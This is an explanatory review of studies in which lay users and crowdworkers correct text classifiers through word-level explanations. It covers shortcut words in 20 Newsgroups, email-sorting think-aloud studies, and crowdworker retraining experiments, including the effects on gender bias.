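# Quality and side effects of lay people's feedback when they debug text classifiers through explanations

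## What a lay person is asked to do when correcting a text classifier

Text classifiers are programs that sort writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or praise and complaint. A developer usually trains one by running an algorithm over many texts that people have already sorted, so that it learns which words go with which category. The trained classifier can score well on tests and still depend on the wrong words. Explanation-based debugging is one way to repair it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's (2021) survey of work on language software, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, defines this as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give in response to explanations of the model.

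The people who correct a classifier may be its developers, specialists such as doctors, or lay users. Lay users are people without machine-learning training, such as crowdworkers, study volunteers, or ordinary users of an e-mail program, though they may know the subject of the texts very well. Asking them for corrections is attractive partly because common sense seems sufficient for the job. For example, anyone can see that the word "Host" has nothing to do with religion. Experiments have to establish to what extent common sense is enough, whether the classifier improves, and how the work affects the person doing it.

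### The loop of explanation, feedback and update

Many demonstrations use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from twenty internet discussion groups. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts in a group on atheism from posts in a group on Christianity. It correctly classified 94.0% of the posts kept out of training. They looked at which words produced the predictions and found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the header, the block of technical lines above a message. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

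A word like this is a shortcut, which is a cue that occurs with a label (the category of a text) in the training data but is not a reason for it, so it fails on other data. "Posting" appears at the top of a message for reasons unrelated to atheism, and a web page about atheism will most likely not contain it.

Debugging runs in a loop. The program shows the person a post, the predicted class and an explanation, typically a short list of the words that counted most. The person gives feedback, for instance by striking out "Posting" and "Host". An update then changes the classifier based on this feedback, and the same person or somebody else may look at new explanations and repeat the process. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), which studies the loop with pictures instead of texts, separates the debugging session, in which a person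 works through a batch of items, from the update step that follows. A lay user may therefore correct dozens of explanations before the classifier changes.

With label feedback, a person only confirms or corrects the predicted class. With word-level feedback, they indicate which words should or should not count towards a class, either by striking words out or, for finer control, by adjusting a bar for each word. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, show the difference with an e-mail sorter. A user who tells the sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal corrects that label but has no direct control over which words the sorter uses. Some systems also ask for rules or for how two neighbouring words should count in combination, which takes more expertise than striking out words.

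*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) cites a 2007 experiment in which annotators took twice as long when they had to do even something as simple as highlight the relevant words as well as choose a label. The survey also repeats a warning that people who label a text correctly may still explain the label badly, because an explanation takes deeper knowledge. For lay users, this seems a more serious problem than the extra time.

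The effect of striking out a word depends on how the system updates the classifier. Some systems edit the classifier's weights, which set how much each word counts. This is quick, but someone has to choose how much to change them. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that a participant said it supported and cut it by 20% for the other class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that it is unclear why 20% is the right figure. In their experiment with crowdworkers, Ribeiro and colleagues instead deleted the marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier.

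It is also possible to leave the data alone and steer the retraining. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Hartmann and Sonntag describe methods that add a second loss to it:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{expl}}$$

The added term grows with the distance between the importance the model gives each word and the importance the person gave it, so retraining moves the model's values closer to the person's. With any of these updates, a mark on one post can change the predictions for many others, so corrections that each improve a single prediction can together make the classifier worse.

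### How the classifier adds up words

The simpler classifiers in these studies treat a text as a bag of words. They record which words occur, and usually how often, and throw away order and grammar. Early experiments favoured one bag-of-words method, naive Bayes, because its workings are easy to show and easy to adjust. For a post *d*, and the classes *A* (atheism) and *C* (Christianity), it computes

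$$\log\frac{P(A\mid d)}{P(C\mid d)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(C)} + \sum_{w\in d}\log\frac{P(w\mid A)}{P(w\mid C)}$$

The left side is the log-odds, and the classifier predicts atheism when it is above zero and Christianity when it is below. The first term on the right depends only on how common each class was in training. Each word *w* in the post then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which depends on how much more often the word appeared in one class than in the other.

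Ribeiro and colleagues used a support vector machine rather than naive Bayes, but their counts can be used to estimate the weight naive Bayes would give "Posting". If the two classes had equally many training posts and the classifier counted each word once per post, the ratio for "Posting" would be 99 to 1, and its natural logarithm would add about 4.6 to the sum. A word three times as common in Christian posts would subtract only about 1.1, so it would take five such words to outweigh this one word from the header.

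The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. "Posting" and "Host" can both come from a single header line, NNTP-Posting-Host, and the classifier then counts one clue twice. A person who strikes out "Posting" sets its term to zero but leaves the term for "Host" unchanged.

For naive Bayes, an explanation of one prediction is a list of the largest terms in the sum. Other classifiers need a separate program to estimate each word's importance, such as LIME, which deletes random sets of words from the text and fits a small linear formula to the changes in the output. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from the same two newsgroups. The classifier put the probability of atheism at 0.58, and "Posting" had an importance of 0.15. Removing the word lowers the probability to 0.43, which reverses the prediction.

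### Used, plausible, and true elsewhere

One can ask whether the classifier uses a given word in an explanation, whether the word looks relevant to a person, and whether it will still predict the class on other data. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the classifier relied on. For naive Bayes, this can be calculated exactly. LIME estimates it, often well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. If an explanation shows a word that the classifier did not use, striking it out has little or no effect on the classifier.

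A word is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, regardless of whether the classifier relies on it or should. Lay users can judge plausibility, but the developer needs to know whether the word will be useful for classifying other data, which a user can't determine from a single post. The crowdworkers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment went by the meaning of the words and did not know that the researchers would test the resulting classifier on texts from outside the dataset.

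Often that is enough. "Posting" looks irrelevant and is irrelevant. But judging by appearance can go wrong in both directions.

A person can delete a word that looks wrong but helps the classifier. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example from the documentation of a free machine-learning library, lists the strongest words for four newsgroups, and "god" counts towards atheism as well as religion. Atheists often argue about God, so the word helps to tell their posts from posts about computer graphics, but somebody who sees it offered as evidence of atheism could easily take it for a mistake. When the developers strip out headers, signatures and quotations, the top words for atheism become "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". "Don" is presumably half of "don't", and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would help to classify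 other texts.

The opposite error is to keep a shortcut because it looks sensible. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that, in a widely used collection of real and fake news articles, the name Reuters appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A news agency's name looks like an excellent sign of real news, so most people would probably leave it in. But a classifier that depends on it is liable to reject genuine reporting from any other source, and a forger could get past it by adding the word "Reuters".

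### Scoring the corrections

When researchers know which words are shortcuts, they can score a person's feedback by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the marked words that are shortcuts, and recall is the share of the shortcuts that the person marked.

Suppose an explanation shows ten words: "posting", "host", "re", "keith", "god", "atheists", "religion", "morality", "people" and "say". The first four are shortcuts ("keith" comes from the name and address of a frequent poster). A lay user marks five words for removal: "posting", "host", "re", "people" and "say". Three of the five marks are correct, so precision is 3/5, or 60%, and the other two marks remove useful words. The user found three of the four shortcuts, so recall is 3/4, or 75%, and the classifier still depends on "keith".

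Neither figure means much alone. Marking all ten words would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, and marking five at random would give 50% and 40% on average. Recall also depends on which shortcuts are counted. If the classifier uses twenty shortcuts and the explanation shows four of them, the same three correct marks give a recall of only 15% over all twenty. Some explanations show no shortcuts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) trained naive Bayes classifiers on pairs of newsgroups and found that the words behind one prediction could look entirely relevant while those behind another were uninformative. A lay user who saw only posts of the first kind would have nothing to correct.

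Calculating precision and recall requires a list of the true shortcuts, which doesn't exist for ordinary data. Researchers can plant shortcuts themselves or write guidelines for what counts as a correct answer, though a score based on guidelines is only as good as the guidelines. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used guidelines. Its participants corrected highlighted words as an exercise in judging when to rely on an AI system, and the screen showed them which highlights they had failed to adjust according to the guidelines.

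Without a list, researchers can measure agreement between people instead, but agreement alone does not show that their choices are correct. People who share a language and a culture also share ideas of what looks relevant, and a hundred of them might agree to keep "Reuters". In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers removed 200 words on average under the better of two ways of choosing which posts to show. At least half of the workers chose 174 of those words, and all of them chose 68. The researchers took this as a sign that people were converging on similar, correct classifiers, and the outside test supports that conclusion.

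The lay users have also all seen the same explanation. Seeing a model's answer or explanation can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with images in which people who saw explanations gave feedback that more closely resembled the AI's reasoning. If the same happens with words, some of the agreement between lay users comes from the explanation they share. This is a good reason to measure closeness to the truth and closeness to the model separately, as Pesenti and colleagues do. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) points out that two people can also disagree without either being careless, because which words best identify a paragraph's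 topic is partly a matter of opinion.

The remaining measures apply to the classifier after the update. The usual one is accuracy on familiar data, meaning texts from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. These texts contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a classifier that relies on the shortcuts can still score well. For example, "posting" appears in almost 20% of the newsgroup test posts, but only twice in the Christian ones, so using the word to tell the groups apart improves accuracy. Scikit-learn's documentation page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* shows how much metadata can raise a score. A naive Bayes classifier for four newsgroups had an F-score (a combination of precision and recall, here for the predicted classes) of 0.88, which fell to 0.77 once the developers removed headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts.

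An out-of-distribution test uses texts from a different source, where the shortcuts no longer help. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity for such a test. They compared their original classifier with one trained after they had removed many of the misleading words from the posts by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on outside web pages |
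|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on hand-cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little that carried over to them. The cleaning raised accuracy by almost twelve points on the web pages but lowered it by more than five points on data from the original source. A lay user who removed exactly the right words could therefore appear to have done damage when the classifier was tested on familiar data. The outside test is the better guide to whether a correction worked, but it covers only one other source, which may contain some of the same shortcuts. It also measures the combined effect of all the corrections, without showing which of them helped.

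### How many studies there are

The evidence on lay users is thin. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni followed citations from well-known papers, ran 16 database queries, checked 234 search results by hand and ended with 15 studies, all in English. Only three of the 15 used crowdworkers. Seven used selected participants, but at least two of those seven relied on people who knew machine learning or language processing. Four used programs that give feedback by a fixed rule, called simulated users, instead of people. One did not report who gave the feedback.

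There is even less evidence on word-level feedback. Only two of the three crowdworker studies asked people to judge individual words; the third asked them to judge learned features inside a neural network. Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, a dataset whose shortcuts are unusually obvious. Simple text cleaning would remove many of them without human feedback, so success on this dataset is little evidence that feedback can fix subtler faults.

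Later reviews cover related topics but do not replace the 2021 count. Hartmann and Sonntag list methods by task, model and type of explanation, but not by who supplied the feedback. Teso and colleagues arrange theirs by the purpose of the interaction and the type of explanation. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* focuses on human users and finds 48 empirical studies, but these cover all kinds of interactive explanations, and most do not involve repairing a text classifier.

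## Interviews and think-aloud studies of people correcting email classifiers

Some of the most detailed evidence about lay users comes from very small studies. Between 2007 and 2011, a group at Oregon State University, with partners elsewhere, showed students a text classifier's predictions and recorded what they said and did while correcting them. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers transcribe the recordings and sort the remarks into categories. This can show why someone strikes out a word, what they have misunderstood, and what they would change if they could. It cannot show how common any of this is among email users, because the think-aloud studies had between nine and 22 participants, all students. The researchers also had no list of true shortcuts to score the corrections against.

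### What people wanted to change

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) studied 13 students with no background in computer science. It used 122 emails that an employee of Enron, an American energy company, had sorted into four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. The Ripper algorithm, which learns if-then rules, put 75% of the emails in the folder the employee had chosen, compared with 60% for Naive Bayes.

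The students worked on paper rather than with the classifiers directly. They got each message with its predicted folder and one of three kinds of explanation, and could write on it whatever they thought would improve the predictions. A rule explanation gave the rule behind the prediction, such as filing messages from a particular address under Resumé. A keyword explanation listed up to five words in the message that counted most for the folder and up to five that counted most against it. A similarity explanation showed the training message that most influenced the prediction, under the heading "Wow!". Each student spent 15 minutes with each kind.

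Nine of the 13 students said they understood the rules best, three chose the keywords and one chose the similar message. In a short test, the researchers asked the students to file a new message as the program would. Nearly everyone succeeded with rules and with keywords, but only four did with similarity. Preferences were more divided, with six of the 13 preferring something other than rules.

The researchers counted 331 criticisms and suggestions.

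| What the student wanted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change how much a word counts | 12% | Put "payroll" ahead of "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat different forms of a word as one |
| Combine words | 5% | Look for "w-2 form" as a phrase |
| Use links between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
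| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Show equally many words for and against |

Nobody told the students what form their feedback should take, but the explanations influenced the form they chose. Of the suggestions about how much a word should count, 69% came in response to keyword explanations, and 63% of the suggestions about combining words came in response to similarity explanations. A different display would probably have changed these percentages.

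Common sense was behind 36% of the suggestions, such as that "qualifications" should be a good word for identifying résumés. Another 30% relied only on knowledge of English, such as that "resume" can also mean to start again. About two thirds of the suggestions therefore needed only what an ordinary reader of English knows. Just 15% relied on knowledge of Enron, such as who its chief executive was, and most of the rest were too vague to categorize. The researchers judged that the two algorithms could incorporate 27% of the suggestions without much alteration and another 24% with more difficulty.

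About one in five of the students' corrections was wrong. They disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of the messages, and were right for 22% of all messages and wrong for 6%. "Right" means agreeing with the owner of the mailbox, which is a harsh standard. For another 22% of the messages, the student and the classifier both disagreed with the owner, who may have known things about the message that nobody else could, or may have misfiled it.

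One student praised the rule that sent everything from a certain colleague to Resumé as "a really good filter". It is hard to say whether the colleague's address is a shortcut. It would be useless on anyone else's mail and would fail if the colleague changed jobs, but a personal mail sorter only has to work on its owner's mail. Another student complained that a similarity explanation had "points" as its only keyword. Naive Bayes had used all the words in the message, but the explanation highlighted only the strongest ones that the two messages shared. Acting on this complaint would have changed the classifier to fix a problem that was only in the explanation.

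In a later study, *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) asked nine students to check labels such as "Seeking Information" on segments of an interview-style transcript instead of e-mail. The students believed that a computer had assigned the labels, but a researcher had done it by hand, and the team had then changed 30% of them at random. For the first half hour the students saw no explanations, and they talked more about combinations of words than about single words. One of them picked out "Why does" as a key phrase. They also mentioned relationships between words or segments 44 times and used the process of elimination 34 times. Combinations had made up only 5% of the suggestions on the e-mail printouts. The comparison is loose because the texts and the task were different, but it fits the idea that a list of single words leads people to answer with single words.

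### Why a missing word should count

In the keyword explanations, students least liked the list of words that counted against the predicted folder. According to the explanation for one personal message, the program would be more sure of its choice without the words "keep", "find", "trader", "book" and "general". No student praised these lists. One student, who asked "If those words weren't in the message?", could not see what the program was doing.

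Those words were at least present. Some versions of naive Bayes also count the words that are absent, which is harder still to explain. For two folders *f* and *g*, they add to the naive Bayes sum a term for every word in the vocabulary that the message *d* lacks:

$$\sum_{w\notin d}\log\frac{1-P(w\mid f)}{1-P(w\mid g)}$$

Suppose "Enron" appears in 80% of the messages in Enron News and 20% of those in Personal. Its presence adds about 1.4 to the score for Enron News, and its absence subtracts the same amount. A rare word's absence has much less effect than its presence. If "policy" appears in 5% of the news messages and 1% of the personal ones, its presence adds 1.6 but its absence subtracts only 0.04. These small amounts can add up, though, because a message lacks nearly all of the thousands of words in the vocabulary.

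People use absence in their own reasoning. When the nine students in the transcript study explained how the labelling should work, they mentioned the absence of something about a third as often as its presence. But when the researchers asked how the computer had decided, none thought it had used absence, and most believed it looked for single keywords.

Telling people outright that a missing feature affected the classification did not help much. Kulesza and colleagues later built a program that labelled transcripts and included sentences such as "The absence of '?' often means that a segment is 'Info Gained'". In a test with 74 people, significantly more participants rated these sentences unhelpful than would be expected if opinion were evenly spread. One called them "very confusing". Yet some rules in the 2007 study also depended on absence, and students found rules the easiest explanations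 to understand. One rule filed a message under Personal if it did not contain "Enron", "process", "term" or "link". The wording may therefore be part of the problem, since a rule gives a complete condition that a person can check, while a list of missing words gives only a few items out of thousands.

A designer could leave absent words out of the explanation. This would make it easier to read but no longer fully faithful, and a user who corrected only the visible words would leave the effect of absent words on the classifier's predictions unchanged.

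### Choosing a fix and foreseeing its effect

In the next e-mail study, people could change the classifier themselves and see the effects. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) reported an early version in *Fixing the program my computer learned*, and Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) gave a fuller account in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, so the two papers are best counted as one study. The 22 participants, again students without a computer science background, worked in pairs so that they would talk to each other. Each pair spent 40 minutes on an inbox of 50 Enron messages, with five folders that already held 20 messages each.

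The participants could ask the program questions such as why a message would go to a certain folder. For some questions, it displayed a row of bars, one for each word, between "Required" at the top and "Forbidden" at the bottom. A bar's height showed how likely the word was to appear in messages in that folder. Dragging a bar changed the word's weight. The program then recalculated its predictions for the entire inbox and highlighted in red those that had changed.

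Kulesza and colleagues searched the transcripts for barriers, moments when a pair was stuck or surprised. They adapted their categories of barriers from earlier research on novice programmers.

| Barrier | What the pair could not work out | Share of all barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which word or message to change | 40% |
| Coordination | How a change affects the other predictions | 28% |
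| Use | Which way, or how far, to move a bar | 12% |
| Understanding | Why the program's response was not what they expected | 3% |
| Design | How to go about fixing the program at all | The remainder |

Each pair met 29 barriers on average (range 7 to 66) and filed only about 16 messages. Practice did not seem to help within the session, since barriers were as likely at the end as at the beginning. Pairs with less confidence in their computer skills met more barriers. The six pairs of women averaged 14 selection barriers and the five pairs of men averaged nine, but the women also examined more words (106 different words, compared with 62). Eleven pairs are also too few to conclude much about either sex.

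Novice programmers in the earlier research had struggled most with use and understanding. Here people had only one control to learn, a movable bar, and they learned it. They had trouble choosing among some 6,000 words. One pair rejected "working" because it "could be used for anything really", then "scheduling" because it could be news and "scientist" because it could be personal. The pair was judging plausibility and could only guess how often each word occurred in each folder. Ten of the 11 pairs asked at some point for an overview of the data, such as which other messages contained a word. The most common request, at 42% of the total, was for concrete advice on how to fix the program: which words to change, by how much, and what would happen as a result.

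Selection barriers also tended to repeat. Pairs named a specific fix after 40% of them but immediately met another selection barrier after 19%. These participants were paid and had a partner to consult, so someone working alone on their own inbox would probably give up sooner.

The coordination barriers had a more technical cause. Some pairs worked on one folder at a time, and as it filled up, the classifier got good estimates of its word frequencies. For the smaller folders, the classifier still had only a few messages to learn from and fitted them too closely, so hardly any new message seemed to match. A reasonable change to a small folder could then send almost the whole inbox to the large one. Kulesza and colleagues call this the popularity effect. Correct feedback about a word can therefore make the classifier worse, and the person who gave it has no obvious way to tell that the word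 was not the cause.

The study did not measure whether the classifiers improved. The participants were filing strangers' mail and could decide for themselves what belonged where, so the original owners' folders were not a fair standard. Afterwards, the participants rated their own success at a median of three out of five. The group later developed the approach into a system called EluciDebug and tested it in a controlled experiment.

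### When the corrections reach the classifier

Some evidence on improvement comes from the first 13 students. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) describe the pen-and-paper study again and then feed its corrections into two learning algorithms. They did this after the sessions, so the students never saw the effect of their feedback and could not revise it. Only two folders had enough messages for a test. The classifiers started from 50 training messages, received feedback on at most 11 more, and then sorted 371 new ones. For comparison, a plain naive Bayes classifier learned from the students' label feedback alone.

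The first algorithm treated word-level feedback as a set of constraints. If a student had struck out a word or played it down, the algorithm deleted it. If a student had said that a word should count more towards a folder, its weight for that folder had to be positive. The word also had to be a better sign of the folder than words the student had passed over:

$$P(f\mid u) \ge P(f\mid v) + \theta$$

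Here *u* is the student's word, *v* is each of the ten most informative words that the student had not chosen, and *θ* sets the size of the required gap. The algorithm fitted the data as well as these constraints allowed.

Using the students' feedback as constraints on the classifier did worse than using label feedback alone, by about five percentage points for feedback on keyword explanations and three for feedback on similarity explanations. Changing the size of the gap that the constraints required made little difference. Stumpf and colleagues found three reasons. Students often named the most obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. Sometimes they named too few words to change any predictions. And some constraints forced the classifier into settings that fitted the data badly. Only this third problem made the classifier worse, and it could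 happen even when the student chose a sensible word.

The second algorithm, user co-training, treated each student's chosen words as a separate small classifier. For every unsorted message, it counted how many of the student's words for a folder appeared and multiplied that count by the probability naive Bayes gave the folder. It then added the ten clearest cases to the training data and retrained. With the keyword feedback, user co-training beat label feedback for 11 of the 13 students, a statistically significant difference. With the similarity feedback, it did so for seven of 12, which could easily be chance. Ordinary co-training, which uses the unsorted messages but not the students' words, brought no gain, so the words themselves seem to have helped.

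Individual results varied widely around the averages. Four students whose classifiers were 44% accurate with label feedback alone reached between 71% and 81% with keyword feedback, while another student's classifier fell from 65% to 51%. With similarity feedback, one student's classifier dropped from 65% to 30%. The researchers looked for a pattern in the cases that got worse and found none.

Even the good result, from user co-training with keyword feedback, averaged only about 77% accuracy across participants. A program that put every message in Personal would have scored 76%, because 283 of the 371 test messages belonged there. The students' keywords improved classifiers that had been doing very badly, but on average only to about the level of that program. Kulesza and colleagues decided against user co-training for their own e-mail prototype because people in an intermediate experiment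 had become frustrated when it seemed not to follow their corrections.

The 74 people who tried the transcript-labelling program give a somewhat larger test. They were students and local residents, and none had experience with machine learning. They could delete words from an explanation or add their own, including phrases and combinations. All of them saw the words behind each label and a mark wherever a prediction had changed. There were four versions of the program, and each person used two:

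- The basic version had nothing further.
- The "logic" version added the sentences about absent words and a count of how many segments each word or phrase could affect.
- The "runtime" version added a pie chart of the program's confidence and a bar that compared how often the person and the program used each label.
- The full version had everything.

Only the runtime version led to significantly better classifiers than label feedback alone. Its F-scores rose by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. With the other three versions, many changes did more harm than good, and there was no significant difference overall. The full version contained everything in the runtime version, yet it brought no such gain. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that seeing so many displays at once may have confused people into giving harmful corrections.

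Some participants' comments raise a different worry, that the displays influenced their feedback in ways unrelated to the text. One person followed the pie chart whenever they were unsure. Another felt that they "HAD to agree with the program", which sounds like anchoring. A third saw the bar comparing the labels, felt driven to make them equal, and so began to favour some labels over others.

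## Experiments that retrain classifiers on crowdworkers' corrections

Crowdsourcing lets researchers collect corrections from hundreds of people instead of a dozen students. Two research groups recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and retrained text classifiers on their answers. The experiments show how this retraining affected the classifiers, including on texts from other sources, but little about why workers made particular corrections, because nobody recorded what they were thinking.

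### Telling a bad classifier from a better one

Before asking for corrections, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether workers could recognise a classifier that relied on shortcuts. The workers compared the original newsgroup classifier with the one trained on hand-cleaned posts. They saw six posts, with a six-word explanation from each classifier side by side, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. With LIME explanations and a varied selection of posts, 89% of workers chose the classifier trained on hand-cleaned posts, which did better on the outside web pages, although the original was more accurate on newsgroup posts.

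The test was fairly easy because workers only had to notice which explanations contained more junk. Still, the explanations probably helped, because participants in an earlier experiment by Groce and colleagues looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup posts without noticing the serious problems in the data.

### Three rounds of deleting words

For the main experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues started with only the original classifier, which classified 57.3% of the web pages correctly. Ten workers each looked at explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they wanted to remove. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training posts and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. Five workers then corrected each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and five more corrected each of the 50, which gave 250 classifiers that each reflected three people's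 successive corrections.

A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so just under 11 minutes of work went into each final classifier, or about 22 seconds per post, including any reading time.

Accuracy on the web pages rose, and the results of different chains became more alike from round to round. The paper shows the gains in a graph but doesn't state them in the text. Boyd-Graber redraws the graph in the lecture slides *Interpretability* on a scale that ends at 80%, so the average gain can't have been more than about 23 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers' own hand-cleaning had brought accuracy to 69.0%.

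The choice of posts also affected the results. In one version of the experiment, a program picked them at random. In the other, it kept adding the post whose explanation contained the most important words not yet covered by those already picked. The second version led to better classifiers, and its workers deleted an average of 200 words per chain, compared with 157 for random posts.

Each worker saw at most 100 words, so the three workers in a chain saw at most 300 different words and had to mark at least two thirds of them to delete 200. They probably deleted some useful words along with the shortcuts. This may have done the classifier little harm, because it still had thousands of other words to use.

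The experiment had no control group of classifiers retrained after the researchers had deleted every word in the explanations without asking anybody. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the workers' judgement and how much simply from deleting the words the classifier relied on most.

### What the workers' agreement shows

Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. The 174 are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because if ten people each marked two thirds of the 200 words at random, at least five of them would mark any given word 92% of the time. All ten would mark it only about 2% of the time, so the 68 unanimous choices seem to reflect real agreement.

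The branching design may also have inflated the agreement. A word that five of the first ten workers deleted was already missing from half of the 250 final classifiers, whatever the later workers thought of it. If the researchers counted agreement by chain, they counted each first-round worker's choice 25 times.

Even real agreement does not show that the words were shortcuts, and the researchers reported neither precision nor recall. Workers can also easily agree and be right on 20 Newsgroups. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a classifier trained without the headers learns the names of frequent posters, and almost anyone would strike out a stranger's surname as readily as a header word. This gives little evidence of how the same workers would treat a shortcut that looks sensible, such as "Reuters".

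The higher accuracy on the web pages doesn't show whether the corrections were right, either. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six users to pick out misleading concepts in two types of image classifier, such as "beach" in a classifier that sorts water birds from land birds. Retraining on this feedback with the researchers' own method improved both types on two image datasets. One classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 25.8% to 51.9%.

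When Enouen and Galhotra merely removed the concepts that the same six users had picked, that classifier's accuracy on its worst combination fell to 13.9%. The same feedback helped or harmed depending on how they updated the classifier. A retrained classifier's accuracy is therefore an uncertain guide to the quality of the corrections, including in the newsgroup experiment.

### Judging what a neural network has learned

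*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) gave crowdworkers a different kind of explanation, word clouds of the features a classifier had learned. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which learn to detect short phrases instead of counting single words. Each network had 30 features, and each feature responded to phrases of two, three or four words and counted towards one class or another. A feature's word cloud showed the phrases it responded to, with larger type for stronger responses. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

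Ten workers answered a question about each cloud, such as whether it suggested a surgeon, a nurse or possibly either. If their pooled answer did not match the class the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the network's last layer on the original data.

The workers did not see which class the network had assigned to a feature, so the assignment could not anchor their answers. In the newsgroup experiment, by contrast, workers started from an explanation of the classifier's prediction. The clouds still limited what people could object to, since they contained only phrases the network had picked out.

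A preliminary experiment tested the quality of the workers' answers. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews in one task and 100 product reviews in the other, so that some features would be useful and others would not. For the restaurant reviews, a feature gained 2 points if a worker thought its word cloud mostly conveyed the sentiment that the network used it for, and lost 2 if the worker thought it mostly conveyed the opposite. Milder answers counted for 1 point or none. The researchers then ranked the features by average score and switched them off ten at a time.

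| Features switched off | F-score, restaurant reviews | F-score, product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten with the highest scores | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten with the lowest scores | 0.743 | 0.821 |

The workers' ratings put the features in the right order on both tasks, since switching off the highest-rated features lowered the networks' scores most. This is better evidence of good judgement than agreement is, because it compares the workers' answers with the effect on the classifier. It is weaker evidence that people can improve a classifier, because switching off the lowest-rated features raised the score slightly for restaurant reviews, by less than the typical variation between the three networks, and lowered it slightly for product reviews.

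The ratings also depended on the display. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with another type of neural network, which reads a text word by word in both directions, removing the highest-rated features no longer did the most damage. On restaurant reviews, removing the top ten lowered the F-score only from 0.799 to 0.798, while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspected that their clouds did not accurately show what these features did. The features also overlapped considerably, so the network performed almost as well without 20 of the 30. In either case, the workers may have judged the clouds sensibly even though their ratings were of little use to the researchers.

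### Gender bias and shifts between datasets

In two further experiments, the researchers tried to repair faults that came from the training data. The table gives averages over three networks per task.

| Task | Features switched off, of 30 | F-score on familiar texts | Result that the debugging was meant to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | 0.950 → 0.934 | Gender gap: 0.250 → 0.163 |
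| Abusive or not | 12 | 0.783 → 0.770 | Gender gap: 0.232 → 0.303 |
| Atheism or Christianity | 14.3 | 0.853 → 0.828 | F-score on outside web pages: 0.731 → 0.799 |
| Good or bad clothing review | 6 | 0.862 → 0.856 | F-score on music reviews: 0.695 → 0.701 |

The gender gap compares error rates. In the task with surgeons and nurses, it is

$$|F - F_{\text{men}}| + |F - F_{\text{women}}|$$

where *F* is the share of all surgeons that the classifier mistakes for nurses, and the other two terms are the same share among biographies that mention men or women. If the classifier mistook 10% of all surgeons, but 5% of the men and 25% of the women, the gap would be 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The researchers calculated a second gap for nurses whom the classifier mistook for surgeons, and it fell even more, from 0.338 to 0.149.

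The workers clearly helped here, but the researchers had firmly told them not to treat gender words as a sign of either job. The workers still kept features that responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", because these do suggest a nurse. The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose main phrases included a gender word. This removed 12 features on average, hardly more than the workers had, yet reduced the first gap to 0.118 and the second to 0.085 while barely lowering the F-score any further.

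In abuse detection, the workers' corrections made the bias worse. The networks had learned from their training data, a collection of tweets, to treat harmless messages about women as abusive. Some features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. A worker asked whether such a feature's word cloud was abusive would reasonably answer yes, so the feature stayed on. With 12 other features disabled, the networks may have relied more on the ones that mixed abuse with gender, though the researchers did not establish why the bias grew. It also grew on a second collection of abusive comments.

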